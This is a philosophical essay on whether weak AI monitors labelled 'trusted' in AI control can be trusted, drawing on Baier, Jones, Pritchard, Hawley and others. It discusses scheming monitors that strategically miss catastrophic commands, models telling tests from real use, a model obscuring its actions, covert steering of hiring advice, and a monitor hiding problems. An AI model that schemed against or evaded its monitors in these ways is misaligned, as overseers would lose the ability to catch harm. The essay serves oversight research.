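A monitor can miss a dangerous action through *honest failure*, when it is not capable enough to catch the action, or through *strategic failure*, when it recognises the danger and deliberately does not report it. The inability argument is meant to rule out strategic failure. A monitor that qualifies as trusted might miss 300 bad actions in 1,000, while an untrusted model misses one. Someone who used only Gambetta's definition and took these rates as their probabilities would trust the untrusted model more.

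To see why overseers might still care about the cause, suppose that two monitors each review 1,000 bad actions and miss 10. Ten of the 1,000 actions are catastrophic. The first monitor's misses are honest failures that fall at random. The probability that none of them falls on a catastrophe is

(990/1000) × (989/999) × … × (981/991) ≈ 0.904,

which leaves a chance of about 9.6% that it misses at least one. The second monitor chooses its misses, and it chooses the ten catastrophes.

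| | Misses fall at random | Misses are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of missing at least one catastrophe | About 9.6% | 100% |
| Catastrophes missed, on average | 0.1 | 10 |
| Score on the other 990 bad actions | About 99% | 100% |

The second monitor lets through a hundred times as many catastrophes but looks slightly better on everything else, so overseers who tested both on ordinary misbehaviour would pick the wrong one. They could tell the two apart only after the catastrophes had happened, by seeing which actions were missed. Random misses would land on exactly those ten actions only about once in 2.6 × 10²³ tries.

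In computer security, Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) distinguishes writing a program that withstands random errors from writing one that withstands an intelligent adversary, who wants it to fail "in the worst possible way at the worst possible time". A program's average failure rate is a fair guide to how well it will withstand random errors, but a poor guide to how well it will withstand an adversary.

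The example may understate the danger of honest failure, because real misses are rarely random. If the catastrophic actions are also the most complicated ones, a weak monitor could miss all ten because it didn't understand them. The misses and the damage would then be the same as if the monitor had failed strategically. Before relying on the 9.6% figure, overseers would therefore need to rule out strategic failure and also know how the monitor's honest failures are distributed.

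The example is also consistent with Gambetta's definition, which concerns the probability of a particular action. The first monitor has a 99% chance of reporting a *catastrophic* command, and the second has no chance. Overseers can't get these probabilities from an overall score alone. They also have to judge what causes the misses. If they thought there was a 1% chance that a monitor was of the second kind, and otherwise took it to be of the first, they should expect it to miss about 0.2 catastrophic commands per thousand bad actions, twice as many as if they were sure it was of the first kind. So a risk-assessment account can treat the "trusted" label as one input to the estimate, but not as the estimate itself.

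### Pritchard on reliability and safety

Duncan Pritchard, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, raises a different objection to basing trust on a success rate in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026). He accepts that generative AI is generally accurate as a source of information but argues that it is still untrustworthy.

Pritchard begins by separating trust in persons from trust in objects. A client trusts a tax adviser to be thorough, and a skydiver trusts a parachute to open. Both involve reliance, but Pritchard thinks trust in objects largely consists of reliance, while trust in persons involves something more. A careless adviser may be perfectly reliable because their boss audits every return, and a client who knows this can rely on the adviser without trusting them.

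Pritchard does not try to settle what the extra element is. He proposes a minimum condition for trusting someone as an informant, which is that they present information they believe to be true. Liars fail it even if what they say happens to be right. So does a character he borrows from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can and should rely on her lessons, but Pritchard thinks that a pupil who gave up a religious upbringing because of them, and then found out that she believed none of it, would feel betrayed. In his view generative AI can't meet the condition at all. It imitates human reasoning without understanding the words it produces, so it has no beliefs to present, and in this respect it is closer to a thermometer than to a liar. (Whether anyone could properly trust a machine as they trust a person is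 a wider question than this condition settles.)

The remaining case is trust in generative AI as an object, for which Pritchard's condition is *safety*. An outcome is safe if it could not easily fail to happen, and fragile if it could. Someone hanging from a penthouse balcony by their hands may be statistically very unlikely to let go, but one slip would make them fall. The same person watching television indoors is safe from the fall. Philosophers call safety a *modal* notion because it concerns ways the world could have been. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine explains that a possibility is easy if very little about the actual world would have to change for it to happen. For example, a worn-out car could easily break down tomorrow, because only one worn part has to give way.

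Pritchard's central case is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, comes close to failing whenever the skydiver pulls the cord. He counts it as reliable but says that nobody should trust it. He argues that skydivers carry a second parachute because two could not easily both fail, not because the first has a low success rate.

He makes the same point about knowledge. Someone who thinks about the odds can be almost certain that their lottery ticket has lost, but they don't know it, because they would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. They can come to know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes great care over the results and could not easily be mistaken. If knowledge requires safety, people can't gain knowledge from an unsafe source when they have no other evidence.

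The parachute is a less convincing case than the lottery ticket, because ordinary probability seems to explain most of our reaction to it. A 99% success rate is terrible for a parachute. Someone who made a hundred jumps with it would have about a 63% chance of at least one failure, so a skydiver has good reason to refuse it without appealing to safety in Pritchard's sense. The second parachute also lowers the probability of disaster, from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand if the two fail independently. And if a parachute nearly fails every time, its owner has reason to doubt that the 99% rate will hold in worse weather.

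Other philosophers of risk doubt that closeness is the right measure. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, concluded that a modal conception is ill-suited to the roles a notion of risk has to play. They preferred to combine probability with a conception based on normalcy, which treats an outcome as less risky the more abnormal it would be. Ebert (2026), in a talk also called *Varieties of Risk*, still defended the conclusion about the modal conception. One criticism of the normalcy view is that risks add up. Smith (2026), in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*, replies that reinterpreting the view can partly avoid this criticism.

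The way risks add up across commands matters a good deal to anyone running a monitor. If a monitor has a one in 100,000 chance of missing each dangerous command and reviews a million of them, its overseers should expect ten misses. If they measured risk only by how close the nearest failure is, the risk of at least one miss in the million would be no greater than the risk on the single command where failure is closest. Safety, in the sense of distance from the nearest failure, may be worth having, but it can't replace an estimate of how many misses to expect.

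### Is generative AI unsafe?

Pritchard's main evidence that generative AI is unsafe is *hallucination*, in which a model states invented facts or cites sources that don't exist. An expert who makes a mistake was at least trying to be accurate, and a liar conveys what they believe to be false, whereas hallucination shows what Pritchard, following Johan Fredrikzon, calls "epistemic indifference". The model usually gives accurate answers because it was trained to imitate experts, but it doesn't aim at accuracy, so it can easily produce a falsehood. Pritchard also points out that models tend to retract a false answer as soon as a user challenges it, and that a model may describe one image correctly but badly misdescribe another that looks identical to a person.

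This argument doesn't fit Pritchard's own definition of safety, which concerns how easily an outcome could fail, not why. By that definition, an indifferent source that rarely comes close to error is safer than a sincere one that often does. To show that AI is less safe than an expert or a newspaper, he would need to compare how easily each goes wrong, but he compares the kinds of mistake they make instead.

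He also treats generative AI as a single source, but people usually trust someone to do a particular thing. We might trust a doctor about a rash but not about a mortgage. A model could likewise be safe on basic arithmetic and unsafe on the details of obscure court cases. Hallucinations about the cases would not show that its arithmetic is fragile.

Some of the evidence Pritchard cites is old for an article about the systems of 2026. His source on images dates from 2019 and concerns image classifiers, not generative models. Readiness to back down is also weak evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone, since a model trained to be agreeable may retract true answers as readily as false ones. Pritchard allows that AI might be aiming to deceive and be very bad at it, but finds this much less plausible than no deceit at all. That view is easier to defend for chatbots that made up references than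 for Claude Mythos Preview, early versions of which obscured what they were doing in rare cases. Such conduct doesn't prove that the model had beliefs or intentions in the full human sense, but it doesn't look like indifference either. Pritchard also says there is a general consensus, with some dissent, that models don't understand what they write, but the title of the survey he cites for this, by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, refers to a "debate".

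Pritchard's own newspaper example suggests another reply. The newspaper is a safe source of lottery results because its procedures would catch a mistake, whatever the person typing the numbers believes. By late 2026 many AI systems also have checking procedures, since they can look up sources, run the code they have written, and submit a mathematical proof to a program that verifies every step. A system that released a proof only after the program had accepted it could not easily give its user an invalid one, although the formal statement might still differ from what the user had in mind. Pritchard would probably answer that the user is then relying on the program, and he accepts that people can gain knowledge from AI with independent support. But newspaper readers don't check the lottery results themselves, and he still lets them trust the newspaper. It is hard to see why the newspaper's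 checking should count if the AI system's does not.

The replies suggest that whether an AI system is a safe source depends on the system and the task. A model answering an obscure question from memory may be just as Pritchard describes. He explicitly leaves open that later systems could do better, but he doubts that AI agents will escape the problem, because developers build them out of generative models.

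### What inability makes safe

Pritchard's idea of safety applies to one outcome at a time, so it is useful for thinking about weak monitors even if it isn't a general test of trustworthiness. One such outcome is that the monitor does not knowingly withhold a report. If the monitor is far too weak to scheme, this outcome is safe, because the monitor would have to be very different to have the abilities it would need to withhold a report knowingly.

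The same monitor's success in reporting the dangerous commands it sees may be fragile. It might catch one command and miss another that differs only slightly, just because the second was a little harder to follow. Control researchers could be right to call this monitor trusted, and Pritchard could be right to call it untrustworthy.

His remedy is to combine an unsafe source with independent checks, but a monitor's overseers generally do this only when it flags a command. A person can then look at the command and correct a false alarm. Otherwise the command runs, usually without anyone looking at it, and the monitor's judgement is then the only reason anyone has to think it harmless.

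If the first outcome rests on inability, its safety depends on how far the model falls short. A little extra information raised the low scores in Phuong and colleagues' awareness tests, and an inability that goes away so easily is fragile, even if the model has failed every test without that information. Overseers therefore have reason to vary the prompt, tools and reasoning time, and to look for failures that persist. Repeating one test many times would measure the model's success rate on that test more precisely, but overseers would learn little about how it performs under slightly different conditions.

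Overseers may correctly believe that a capable model isn't scheming against them. But suppose that slightly different training data would have produced a schemer with the same good record. The overseers could then easily have been wrong, so their belief would be true by what Pritchard calls *veritic luck*, and by his standard they would not know that the model is safe to use. If instead the model's goals would have come out much the same under any similar training, its good behaviour could be as safe as the weak model's inability. The overseers would need evidence about those goals to tell which case they were in.

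## Trust as reliance on goodwill

Parents who count only on a babysitter's desire for money may be right to think there is little risk in leaving the children with her. On Baier's *goodwill account*, they rely on her but don't trust her, because they are not counting on her goodwill towards them.

Baier also held that when we trust people, we leave them able to harm us. This makes her account awkward to apply to models that are called "trusted" because they are weak.

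### Letting other people take care of things

Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill. She explained in her *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) that people can accept this vulnerability without deciding to, or even thinking about it. A passenger who falls asleep on a train may be trusting the strangers in the next seats without having considered what they might do.

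People accept this vulnerability because they cannot look after everything they value alone, and anyone close enough to help can usually also do harm. Baier therefore described trust as letting others take care of something we value and use their own judgement about how. She called this freedom to judge a *discretionary power*, and thought that even simple errands involve some of it. A reader of her paper objected that a child sent to post a letter has no discretion. Baier answered that the mailbox might be sealed, in which case the parent trusts the child to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge or go too far looking for another box.

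Discretion also lets people hide deliberate harm. A surgeon or plumber who deliberately acts against our interests can pretend that the result was an honest mistake, keep our trust and harm us again. Baier thought that trust makes us especially vulnerable to such disguised ill will. Strategic failure by a monitor raises a similar worry, since its overseers could easily mistake it for honest failure.

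Baier thought the benefits of discretion were inseparable from the danger. She had known mailmen in Greek villages and small Austrian towns who read her postcards and told her the news as they handed them over. Because they knew her plans, they could deliver her mail to a new address without instructions, but the same knowledge could have helped a blackmailer.

Goodwill alone does not make someone trustworthy, because people can mean well and still overstep. Baier imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. The parents did not leave decorating the house to her, so she has acted in an untrustworthy way, even though she meant well.

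### Jones on counting on someone

In 1996, Karen Jones proposed a more detailed goodwill account, which Zac Cogley quotes and revises in *Trust and the Trickster Problem*. On Jones's account, when we trust someone, we are optimistic that their goodwill and competence will extend to our dealings with them, and we expect them to be "directly and favorably moved" by the thought that we are counting on them.

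The second part requires more than general kindness. Jones required that the thought of being relied on carry real weight with the trusted person, though it need not outweigh everything else. Suppose a man relies on a friend for a lift to the hospital. She may sometimes have a more urgent duty, but if she always notices that he needs her and always finds something more important to do, he has no reason to trust her about lifts.

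Jones thought the optimism was a feeling, closer to hope than to prediction, that influences how we interpret what people do. Othello trusts Iago, so he misses signs of danger that would be obvious to anyone else. Cogley replaces this optimism with a belief that the other person will come through, arguing that a belief can bias people just as much and that we can hope someone will come through without trusting them to. For example, a woman whose husband has been unfaithful might stop checking on him because the worry is making her and her children miserable. In Cogley's terms, she has *entrusted* the marriage to him, but she has taken a gamble and may not trust him at all.

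The distinction between entrusting and trusting is also useful for AI control. Giving a model a task does not show that developers trust it, because they may only have decided that the risk is worth taking.

### The confidence trickster

Baier pointed out that comedians, advertisers and blackmailers depend on other people's reactions without trusting them. They do not need their audiences, customers or victims to feel any goodwill. The philosopher Richard Holton raised the harder case of a confidence trickster who begs a kind stranger for money. The trickster relies on the stranger's goodwill but does not seem to trust the stranger.

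Cogley's example is Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud. Suppose Madoff tells a potential investor that a deal will collapse without her money, and he expects the thought that he is counting on her to move her to help. He therefore meets the conditions of Jones's account, even after Cogley replaces optimism with belief. But if she turns him down, he will look for someone else, and it would be unreasonable of him to feel betrayed.

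Holton answered that trust is reliance from the *participant stance*, the attitude we take towards people we hold responsible for what they do. Pamela Hieronymi developed this idea by suggesting that when we trust people, we expect them to act on the reasons they have, much as we form expectations about our own future by thinking about what we have reason to do.

Cogley doubts that this helps. A driver at a crossroads may expect the man in the other car to give way because he wants to avoid accidents and fines. She is thinking about his reasons, and he may even have told her what they are, but if he pulls out in front of her, she will feel angry rather than betrayed. Madoff may also understand his victim's reasons very well.

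Cogley bases his own solution on what people feel betrayed *about*. He thinks that in the clearest cases they feel that someone has damaged an important relationship, such as a friendship or a marriage, in which each person owes the other goodwill. He concludes that to trust people, we must also believe that they owe us goodwill. On this account, Madoff doesn't trust his victim, because he is only pretending to be a friend and knows that his victim owes him no goodwill.

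This solves the problem but narrows the account. Most of us would say we trust a dry cleaner to return our clothes in good condition, although dry cleaners hardly owe us a friend's goodwill. Cogley replies that a customer who gets back a torn shirt feels angry and disappointed but not betrayed, so this may not be the relevant kind of trust. He leaves open whether doctors and patients have the right sort of relationship for it.

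The solution also depends on what tricksters believe. A man who has convinced himself that his rich aunt owes him her support could meet Cogley's conditions for trust while lying to her about where the money is going. That may be the right result, since he might feel betrayed if she refused, although he would have no right to feel that way.

### Strangers and unwanted trust

Another objection is that we trust strangers without assuming they feel any goodwill towards us. Baier knew of such cases and thought that very little goodwill might be enough. In her example, someone looks around a dark library, judges the few other people there to be harmless, and goes in among the shelves.

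Baier concluded that the visitor's trust in the others covers "peace and safety here and now", but not long-term safety. The visitor trusts them to do more than keep their distance, and would be grateful if someone pushed the visitor out of the way of falling books. But if someone grabbed the visitor from behind to teach them to be more careful, the visitor would have good reason to object, even if the lesson was sincere.

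The example shows that trusting strangers involves more than expecting them to do nothing, but it is less clear that this trust involves expecting goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests we might instead presume that strangers are committed to common decency. A person with that commitment would behave well in the library without feeling anything toward the other visitors. Unless this commitment counts as goodwill, which would make the term very broad, we can trust people without relying on their goodwill.

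People also sometimes object to being trusted. An employee may object to a colleague counting on her to help cover up a mistake, even if she doesn't mind his good opinion of her. This would be hard to explain with a theory that mentions only goodwill, which is one reason Jones added the expectation that the other person will be moved by our reliance. Baier suggested that proper trust gives the trusted person some chance to accept or refuse it.

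### Jones's change of mind

Jones later gave up the goodwill account. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a draft of a paper she published in 2012, she notes that neither she nor Baier had defined goodwill. If goodwill means friendly feelings, the account excludes too many people we trust. If goodwill also includes honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it becomes a "meaningless catch all" for any positive motive, which need not concern the person who trusts.

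Baier remarks that goodwill excludes motives compatible with ill will, but this does not settle the matter either, because we would then have to define ill will. Jones describes herself on a bad morning, snarling at everyone but still doing what some of the people around her are counting on her to do.

Jones proposed a simpler condition. A person is trustworthy towards someone in a given area if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that the other person is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. People may do this out of friendship, professional conscientiousness or other motives. Jones no longer thought a theory of trustworthiness had to choose between these motives, since what matters is that they lead someone to give the right weight to another person's dependence.

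Fear does not count as goodwill. Someone who is afraid of you will keep careful track of what you expect, but only to avoid punishment. Jones suggests imagining that the frightened person believes there is no chance of punishment this time, in which case they no longer care that you are relying on them.

Jones makes a similar point against Hardin's encapsulated interest account of trust, using his own example from *The Brothers Karamazov*. The merchant Trifonov and an army officer use army money for their joint profit, and for years Trifonov does what the officer expects. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that they had any arrangement. In Jones's view, Trifonov had never treated the officer's dependence on him as a reason to do what the officer expected.

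Jones still accepted that anyone who responds to another's dependence shows them "a measure of goodwill", but she thought it a mistake to look for further goodwill behind the response. Her new condition is easier to apply to AI models than the old one, because overseers can ask what a model would do if they were counting on it and it had nothing to gain, without first deciding whether it has friendly feelings.

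### Why inability leaves no occasion for trust

Baier wrote that we have to let others into positions where they can, "if they choose", injure what we care about. A weak monitor can contribute to harm, since a dangerous command may run if the monitor fails to report it. But if the inability argument succeeds, its overseers can rule out strategic failure without relying on its goodwill. The evidence for labelling a model "trusted" therefore also makes it unnecessary to trust the model, in Baier's sense, not to scheme.

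*The Moral Weight of Trust*, published by the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, quotes a 1992 article in which Baier argued that only someone with limited knowledge and control can trust. An all-knowing and all-powerful God could not trust. By the same reasoning, overseers who could see everything a model was planning and prevent any of it would have no occasion to trust it.

This is not an objection to using weak monitors, because overseers may well prefer an arrangement that does not depend on anyone's goodwill.

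The messenger who cannot read is unable to read the letter even if he lacks goodwill, but he could still throw it away or sell it to someone who can read. If he found the bridge closed, he would also have to decide whether to wait, find another route or bring the letter back, like the child at the sealed mailbox. The sender may therefore trust him to deliver the letter while relying only on his illiteracy to prevent him from reading it. So the argument shows only that the sender has no occasion to trust him with respect to the harm he cannot do.

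Some kinds of inability are compatible with trust. We might say as praise that a loyal friend *couldn't* betray us, meaning that she has the knowledge and opportunity but cares too much to use them. If she became cleverer or better at lying, we would have no less reason to trust her. The messenger's inability is different, because it would end if he learned to read, and the sender would then wonder about his motives. The inability argument is about missing skills of this kind.

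Jones's later account suggests another reason why the weakest models are poor candidates for trust. To respond to other people's reliance, an agent has to recognise that they are counting on it and roughly what they are counting on it to do. A schemer needs some of the same understanding, since it has to know what its overseers expect in order to deceive them. A model that knows almost nothing about its situation may therefore be unable either to scheme or to be trustworthy in Jones's sense.

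The two abilities do not overlap completely, because a schemer also needs stealth. A model might recognise that people rely on it and treat that as a reason to be careful, but be too clumsy to get away with serious misbehaviour.

### Partial inability and helpful training

Models are often incapable of some kinds of harm but capable of others. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, fell well short of Phuong and colleagues' overall threshold but was good at secretly steering people towards the worse job applicant. A company could accept that this model was too weak to sabotage its computer systems and still have to worry about its hiring advice. If nobody checks that advice, the company is depending on the model not to use an ability it has. On Baier's account, the question of trust therefore arises for hiring but not for sabotage.

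The evidence of inability may also be inconclusive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests leave a 5% chance that a monitor is able to scheme. If its overseers know nothing about its inclinations, they can conclude only that the chance of its scheming is at most 5%. If they have good reason to think that a monitor with this training would scheme only one time in ten even if it could, their estimate falls to 0.5%. This reduction comes from a judgement about the model's disposition, which is closer to reliance on goodwill than to reliance on weakness.

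Baier's account allows trust to be combined with other kinds of reliance. In her example, we can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him protect the food from poisoners, and also trust him to want his customers to stay well. Overseers could likewise rely mainly on a model's limited capabilities and also trust it a little.

Training even a very weak model to be helpful might give it a kind of goodwill. But Baier distinguished goodwill from dependable habits, and the model's helpfulness could be more like a habit. Jones's treatment of fear suggests a way to tell the two apart. We could test the model in cases where what people are counting on it to do differs from what training has usually rewarded, and see which it does. A very weak model might not understand such cases well enough for the result to mean much.

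Jones allows in her 1996 paper, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that we can trust "agents, natural or artificial", but not mere machinery. On her early account, an AI model could therefore have goodwill.

A weak model that does have goodwill may be trustworthy to some degree, but its overseers are not trusting it in Baier's sense if they rely only on its weakness. Similarly, the messenger who cannot read might happen to be the sender's devoted brother. If the sender chose him because he cannot read, and would have chosen any other illiterate man just as readily, his devotion played no part in the choice.

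### What goodwill would require of a capable model

If a model is capable enough to scheme, overseers who want to trust it in Baier's sense need confidence that it will not use its power against them. On Jones's later account, the model would have to treat their reliance on it as a compelling reason to do what they rely on it to do, even when it could let them down without anyone finding out. A monitor like this would report a dangerous command because people were depending on it to do so, not just because it expected them to check.

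The monitor would also have to respect the limits of its job. A well-meaning monitor might hide a minor problem to spare a tired engineer, or a serious one because it thought the company was better off not knowing. Like Baier's babysitter who paints the nursery, it would be exceeding the discretion it was given. Baier held that people who trust others with discretion also trust them not to mislead anyone about how they have used it. For a monitor, this would mean being honest about what it chose not to report.

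A model with goodwill towards its overseers would not necessarily be good in general. In her Tanner Lectures, Baier remarks that a death squad may consist of entirely trustworthy co-workers. A model could be just as faithful to people who use it for something terrible. A model with excellent values might refuse to help such people, so they would be right not to trust it with their plans.

One advantage of relying on someone's goodwill is that it can survive their knowing about the reliance. Baier proposed that a relationship of trust is morally bad to the extent that one person relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew it was being relied on. Fear and ignorance tend to weaken in this way, but love and concern for a shared good usually do not. She meant her proposal as a moral test for relationships between people, and allowed exceptions such as the secrecy of intelligence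 officers.

The same contrast has a practical use for models. A model that can't defeat its overseers' safety plan because it lacks information might become able to if it read the whole plan. A model that really cared about what its overseers had entrusted to it could read the whole plan without becoming more inclined to defeat it.

In AI control, a model can be labelled trusted without having goodwill, and a weak model can qualify even if it is indifferent to its overseers. If a model is too capable to qualify through weakness, its overseers have to decide how much discretion to give it. Baier thought that a sensible husband who believed that only fear kept his wife to her duties would reduce her discretion almost to nothing, because she could use it to change the balance of power between them. Overseers could restrict a capable model in the same way, but they would lose much of the benefit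 of using it. If they give it discretion that they cannot fully check, and are not confident of its goodwill, they are entrusting work to a model they do not trust.

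## Trust as commitment, and whether a machine can be trusted

Several philosophers explain trust by what we can hold a person to, rather than by a special motive in that person. For example, a customer can trust a dry cleaner without supposing that he feels any goodwill towards her. She may think only that he took her money and owes her a clean shirt. These accounts seem at first to suit machines better than accounts that require goodwill, because nobody would have to show that a machine cares about anyone.

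Andrew Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security* (2020), illustrates the idea with two pairs of flatmates. John has a deadline tonight and no time to shop for dinner. He knows his flatmate Elis will be buying food, and that he can take some from the shared fridge without Elis noticing. Maria has the same problem, but her flatmate Izzy has promised to buy her dinner. If the fridge stays empty, both John and Maria will go hungry, but only Maria can say someone let her down. Izzy's reasons for promising hardly seem to matter to whether Maria was let down.

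### Holding others responsible

On Holton's account, the difference is in the attitude of the person relying. Maria takes the participant stance towards Izzy, so she holds Izzy responsible and is ready to feel betrayed. John is only using a regularity in Elis's week.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections. One is that the stance does not explain when someone is justified in feeling betrayed. If a cyclist knocks Izzy down on her way to the shop, Maria has no reason to feel betrayed, although her stance towards Izzy hasn't changed. The other, from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, is that we take this stance in many dealings that have nothing to do with trust. In her example, a man has come to rely on his partner to cook dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person, but she never agreed to cook and doesn't want him to make it a matter of trust. If she stops,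 he has no grounds for feeling betrayed.

People easily take something like the participant stance towards machines, as when they get angry with a printer. An engineer may be furious with a monitor that let a destructive command through, but once she has calmed down she will probably ask who chose the monitor, who tested it and who decided how many people should be on call. She cannot sensibly hold the monitor responsible if it was too weak a model to understand what the command would do.

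Margaret Urban Walker developed Holton's idea by distinguishing *predictive* expectations, about what people will do, from *normative* expectations, about what they should do. She wrote, "Trust links reliance with responsibility," as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of her 2006 book *Moral Repair*. We may say that we trust a bridge, but we only predict that it will hold. Walker allowed trustworthy people almost any motive, including pride in their role and fear of penalties, whereas Jones ruled out fear.

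An overseer who says that a monitor "should have caught that" is not necessarily holding it responsible. "Should" can also express a prediction, as in "the train should be here by now", or a standard for a kind of object, as in "a kettle should switch itself off". Walker's normative expectations go with demanding an explanation or amends, and a weak monitor can offer neither. A language model will print an apology if asked, but it is not accepting responsibility if it never understood the command.

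### Knowing that someone is counting on you

*Trust-responsive* accounts add the condition that we expect the person we trust to treat our reliance as a reason. Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit write that the "manifest fact" of our reliance should weigh with that person. On Jones's later account, which is also trust-responsive, a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a compelling reason to act.

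In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Jones thinks we need a concept of trust because we can count on other people to respond to the fact that we are counting on them. Jones contrasts this with interactions that require fewer abilities. People can control a river with embankments, but the river cannot anticipate what they will do. A dog can anticipate another dog's attack and change its own behaviour. People can also take into account that someone else's plans depend on what they themselves will do. Share traders do this constantly, as each guesses what the others expect, but none of them counts on the others to care about the effect on anyone else.

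A weak monitor probably cannot take that step, even if it reports more carefully when told in its instructions that people depend on its reports. On Jones's account, someone treats a consideration as a reason only if it plays a justifying role in their deliberation about what to do. The sentence in the monitor's instructions might trigger more careful reporting without playing that role. Researchers could test this by changing whether anyone actually relies on the monitor and leaving it to infer this from its circumstances. A very weak model would presumably behave the same either way.

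Overseers may prefer a monitor that can't tell when people are really relying on it, because one that can tell could probably also distinguish a test from real use, which would help it scheme.

One objection to these accounts is that they require too much awareness from the person we trust. Baier thought that we often trust people who have no idea we trust them. If she was right, overseers might still be able to trust a monitor that is unaware they rely on it, but they would need some other reason to think it owed them anything.

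### Hawley's commitment account

Hawley offered such a reason in a 2014 paper. On her account, I trust you to do something if I think you are committed to doing it and I rely on you to keep that commitment. Maria trusts Izzy because Izzy promised. The partner who expects his dinner does not trust the cook to make it, because he knows she has no commitment to cook.

Hawley's idea of commitment is very broad. People can acquire a commitment through a role or by convention, without saying anything, and even against their wishes. They don't have to know that anyone is trusting them, and the commitment can be to someone other than the person who trusts them. If your daughter's friend promises to take her home from a party, you can trust the friend to do it, although the friend promised you nothing. People are trustworthy in some respect if they act in accordance with their commitment, whatever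 their motive.

A weak monitor comes closest to meeting this account, which requires a commitment but no feelings or understanding that its overseers rely on it. Jonathan Tallant's *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017) gives the example of a shelf, which nobody blames for falling because it has no commitment to hold up books.

A monitor's role may not be enough to give it a commitment. A night watchman acquires a commitment by taking the job, but the camera above his desk has much the same job and no commitment to do it. One difference is that the watchman can refuse the work, or warn his employer not to count on him tonight. This seems to matter even for commitments that people acquire by accident, since, according to Hawley, we can usually avoid them by warning others not to rely on us. A weak monitor cannot sincerely give such a warning. It may produce the sentence "I will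 report anything suspicious", but that doesn't show it has made a commitment, since a parrot could be taught to say the same thing.

Perhaps the commitment belongs to the company that built the monitor. The overseers would then trust the company and merely rely on its product, much as we might trust a locksmith and rely on a lock. Hawley might have disagreed. Matthew Bennett (2023) explains in *Trusting groups* that she doubted whether the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett thinks her arguments shift the burden of proof to those who speak of trusting groups, but defends the idea that we can trust them. If Hawley was right, the overseers would have to look for commitments among the individual engineers.

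Suppose a monitor could have commitments. If a scheming model reported every dangerous command for a year just to keep its position as monitor, it would have been trustworthy in that respect during that year, because on the commitment account its motive would not count against it. The motive would still matter to its overseers as evidence of whether it would keep meeting its commitment the next year.

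### The shipwrecked sailor

Kirton argues that trust and commitment do not always go together. His main example is a psychiatric patient, a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. After about twelve hours in the water, he saw a destroyer from his own side rescue the officers first, although they were fairly safe in lifeboats. The enlisted men clinging to his raft waited another six or seven hours, and some drowned. The rescue upset him more than the enemy attack had. On Kirton's account, the rescuers did what they were committed to doing by following a procedure the veteran understood, but he still felt betrayed.

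A defender of Hawley might reply that the veteran mistakenly believed the navy was committed to rescuing him promptly. Kirton rejects this, saying that the veteran was under no illusions about the procedure. The account Kirton quotes does not quite support this. It reports that the *psychiatrist* accepted the procedure as part of normal military order, while the veteran was horrified at the "realization" that his own side considered him expendable. If he came to realise this, he may well have believed otherwise before.

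In Kirton's other, better example, two people agree to a casual sexual relationship in which neither has to be faithful, and one of them feels betrayed when the other sees someone else. Neither can easily have been mistaken about the agreement. Hawley's defender could still say that the feeling is real but that no one has betrayed anyone. Kirton grants that feeling betrayed and being betrayed can each occur without the other, but he wants to explain what makes people vulnerable to the feeling. Hawley wanted to know when trust is an appropriate response to the situation, so they may disagree less than they seem to.

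In Kirton's view, the vulnerability comes from our need for secure attachments. People who betray us show that we do not matter to them, or to a group we belong to. This is mostly a theory about the person who trusts. A lonely user who has grown attached to a chatbot could feel betrayed by it, and the feeling would be evidence of the user's needs, whatever the chatbot was like. Overseers are unlikely to feel rejected by a weak monitor, because their concern with it is practical, like John's concern with the contents of the fridge.

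### Reliable but not trustworthy

Joshua Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI systems but can't trust them. He compares a thief who has watched a house for a month, and relies on its owner to leave at nine on Monday as usual, with a chronically ill patient who has had the same doctor for fifteen years. Both rely on someone, but only the patient also trusts that person.

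Hatherley gives two reasons why AI systems fall on the thief's side of this contrast. The first is that they have no motives, so they cannot feel goodwill towards us or make our interests their own. Hardin had already written that he would not, in the usual sense, trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one built to serve his interests. Hatherley's second reason is that trusting people places them under an obligation, and a machine cannot have obligations. If an AI system gives a wrong diagnosis and the patient dies, it would be misguided to blame the system rather than its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley concludes that talk of "trustworthy AI" rests on a misunderstanding and that "reliable AI" would be a better phrase. Mark Ryan also argued in 2020 that we can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

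The argument about motives is easier to accept for the systems that Hatherley had in mind, such as those that detect eye disease from a photograph, than for AI agents. An agent may now work towards a goal for hours and change its approach whenever something blocks it. That goal may not be a motive in the full human sense, but it helps explain what the agent does, as a motive would, so anyone who says that the agent has no motivation at all needs to argue for that. A weak monitor that reads a command and scores how suspicious it looks is much more like the medical systems. Hatherley's conclusion therefore holds best for the models that control researchers call trusted.

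The argument about blame assumes that a machine is either fully responsible or not responsible at all. Parents may trust a five-year-old to carry the eggs home, but they would not hold her as responsible as an adult if she dropped them. If responsibility comes in degrees among people, some future machine might have a little of it. This does little to show that a weak monitor can be responsible, since it understands its task less well than the child understands hers.

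Other philosophers are more willing to apply the vocabulary of trust to machines. Iason Gabriel and colleagues (2024) defended a broader use of "trust" for AI assistants, and Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) went further and tried to show that artefacts have obligations. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward 2026) summarises Simion and Kelp's proposal as the view that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that an artefact's obligations come from the norms attached to its functions. An artefact's *design function* is what its makers meant it to do. It may also have an *etiological function*, which is roughly the effect that explains why people go on making or using it.

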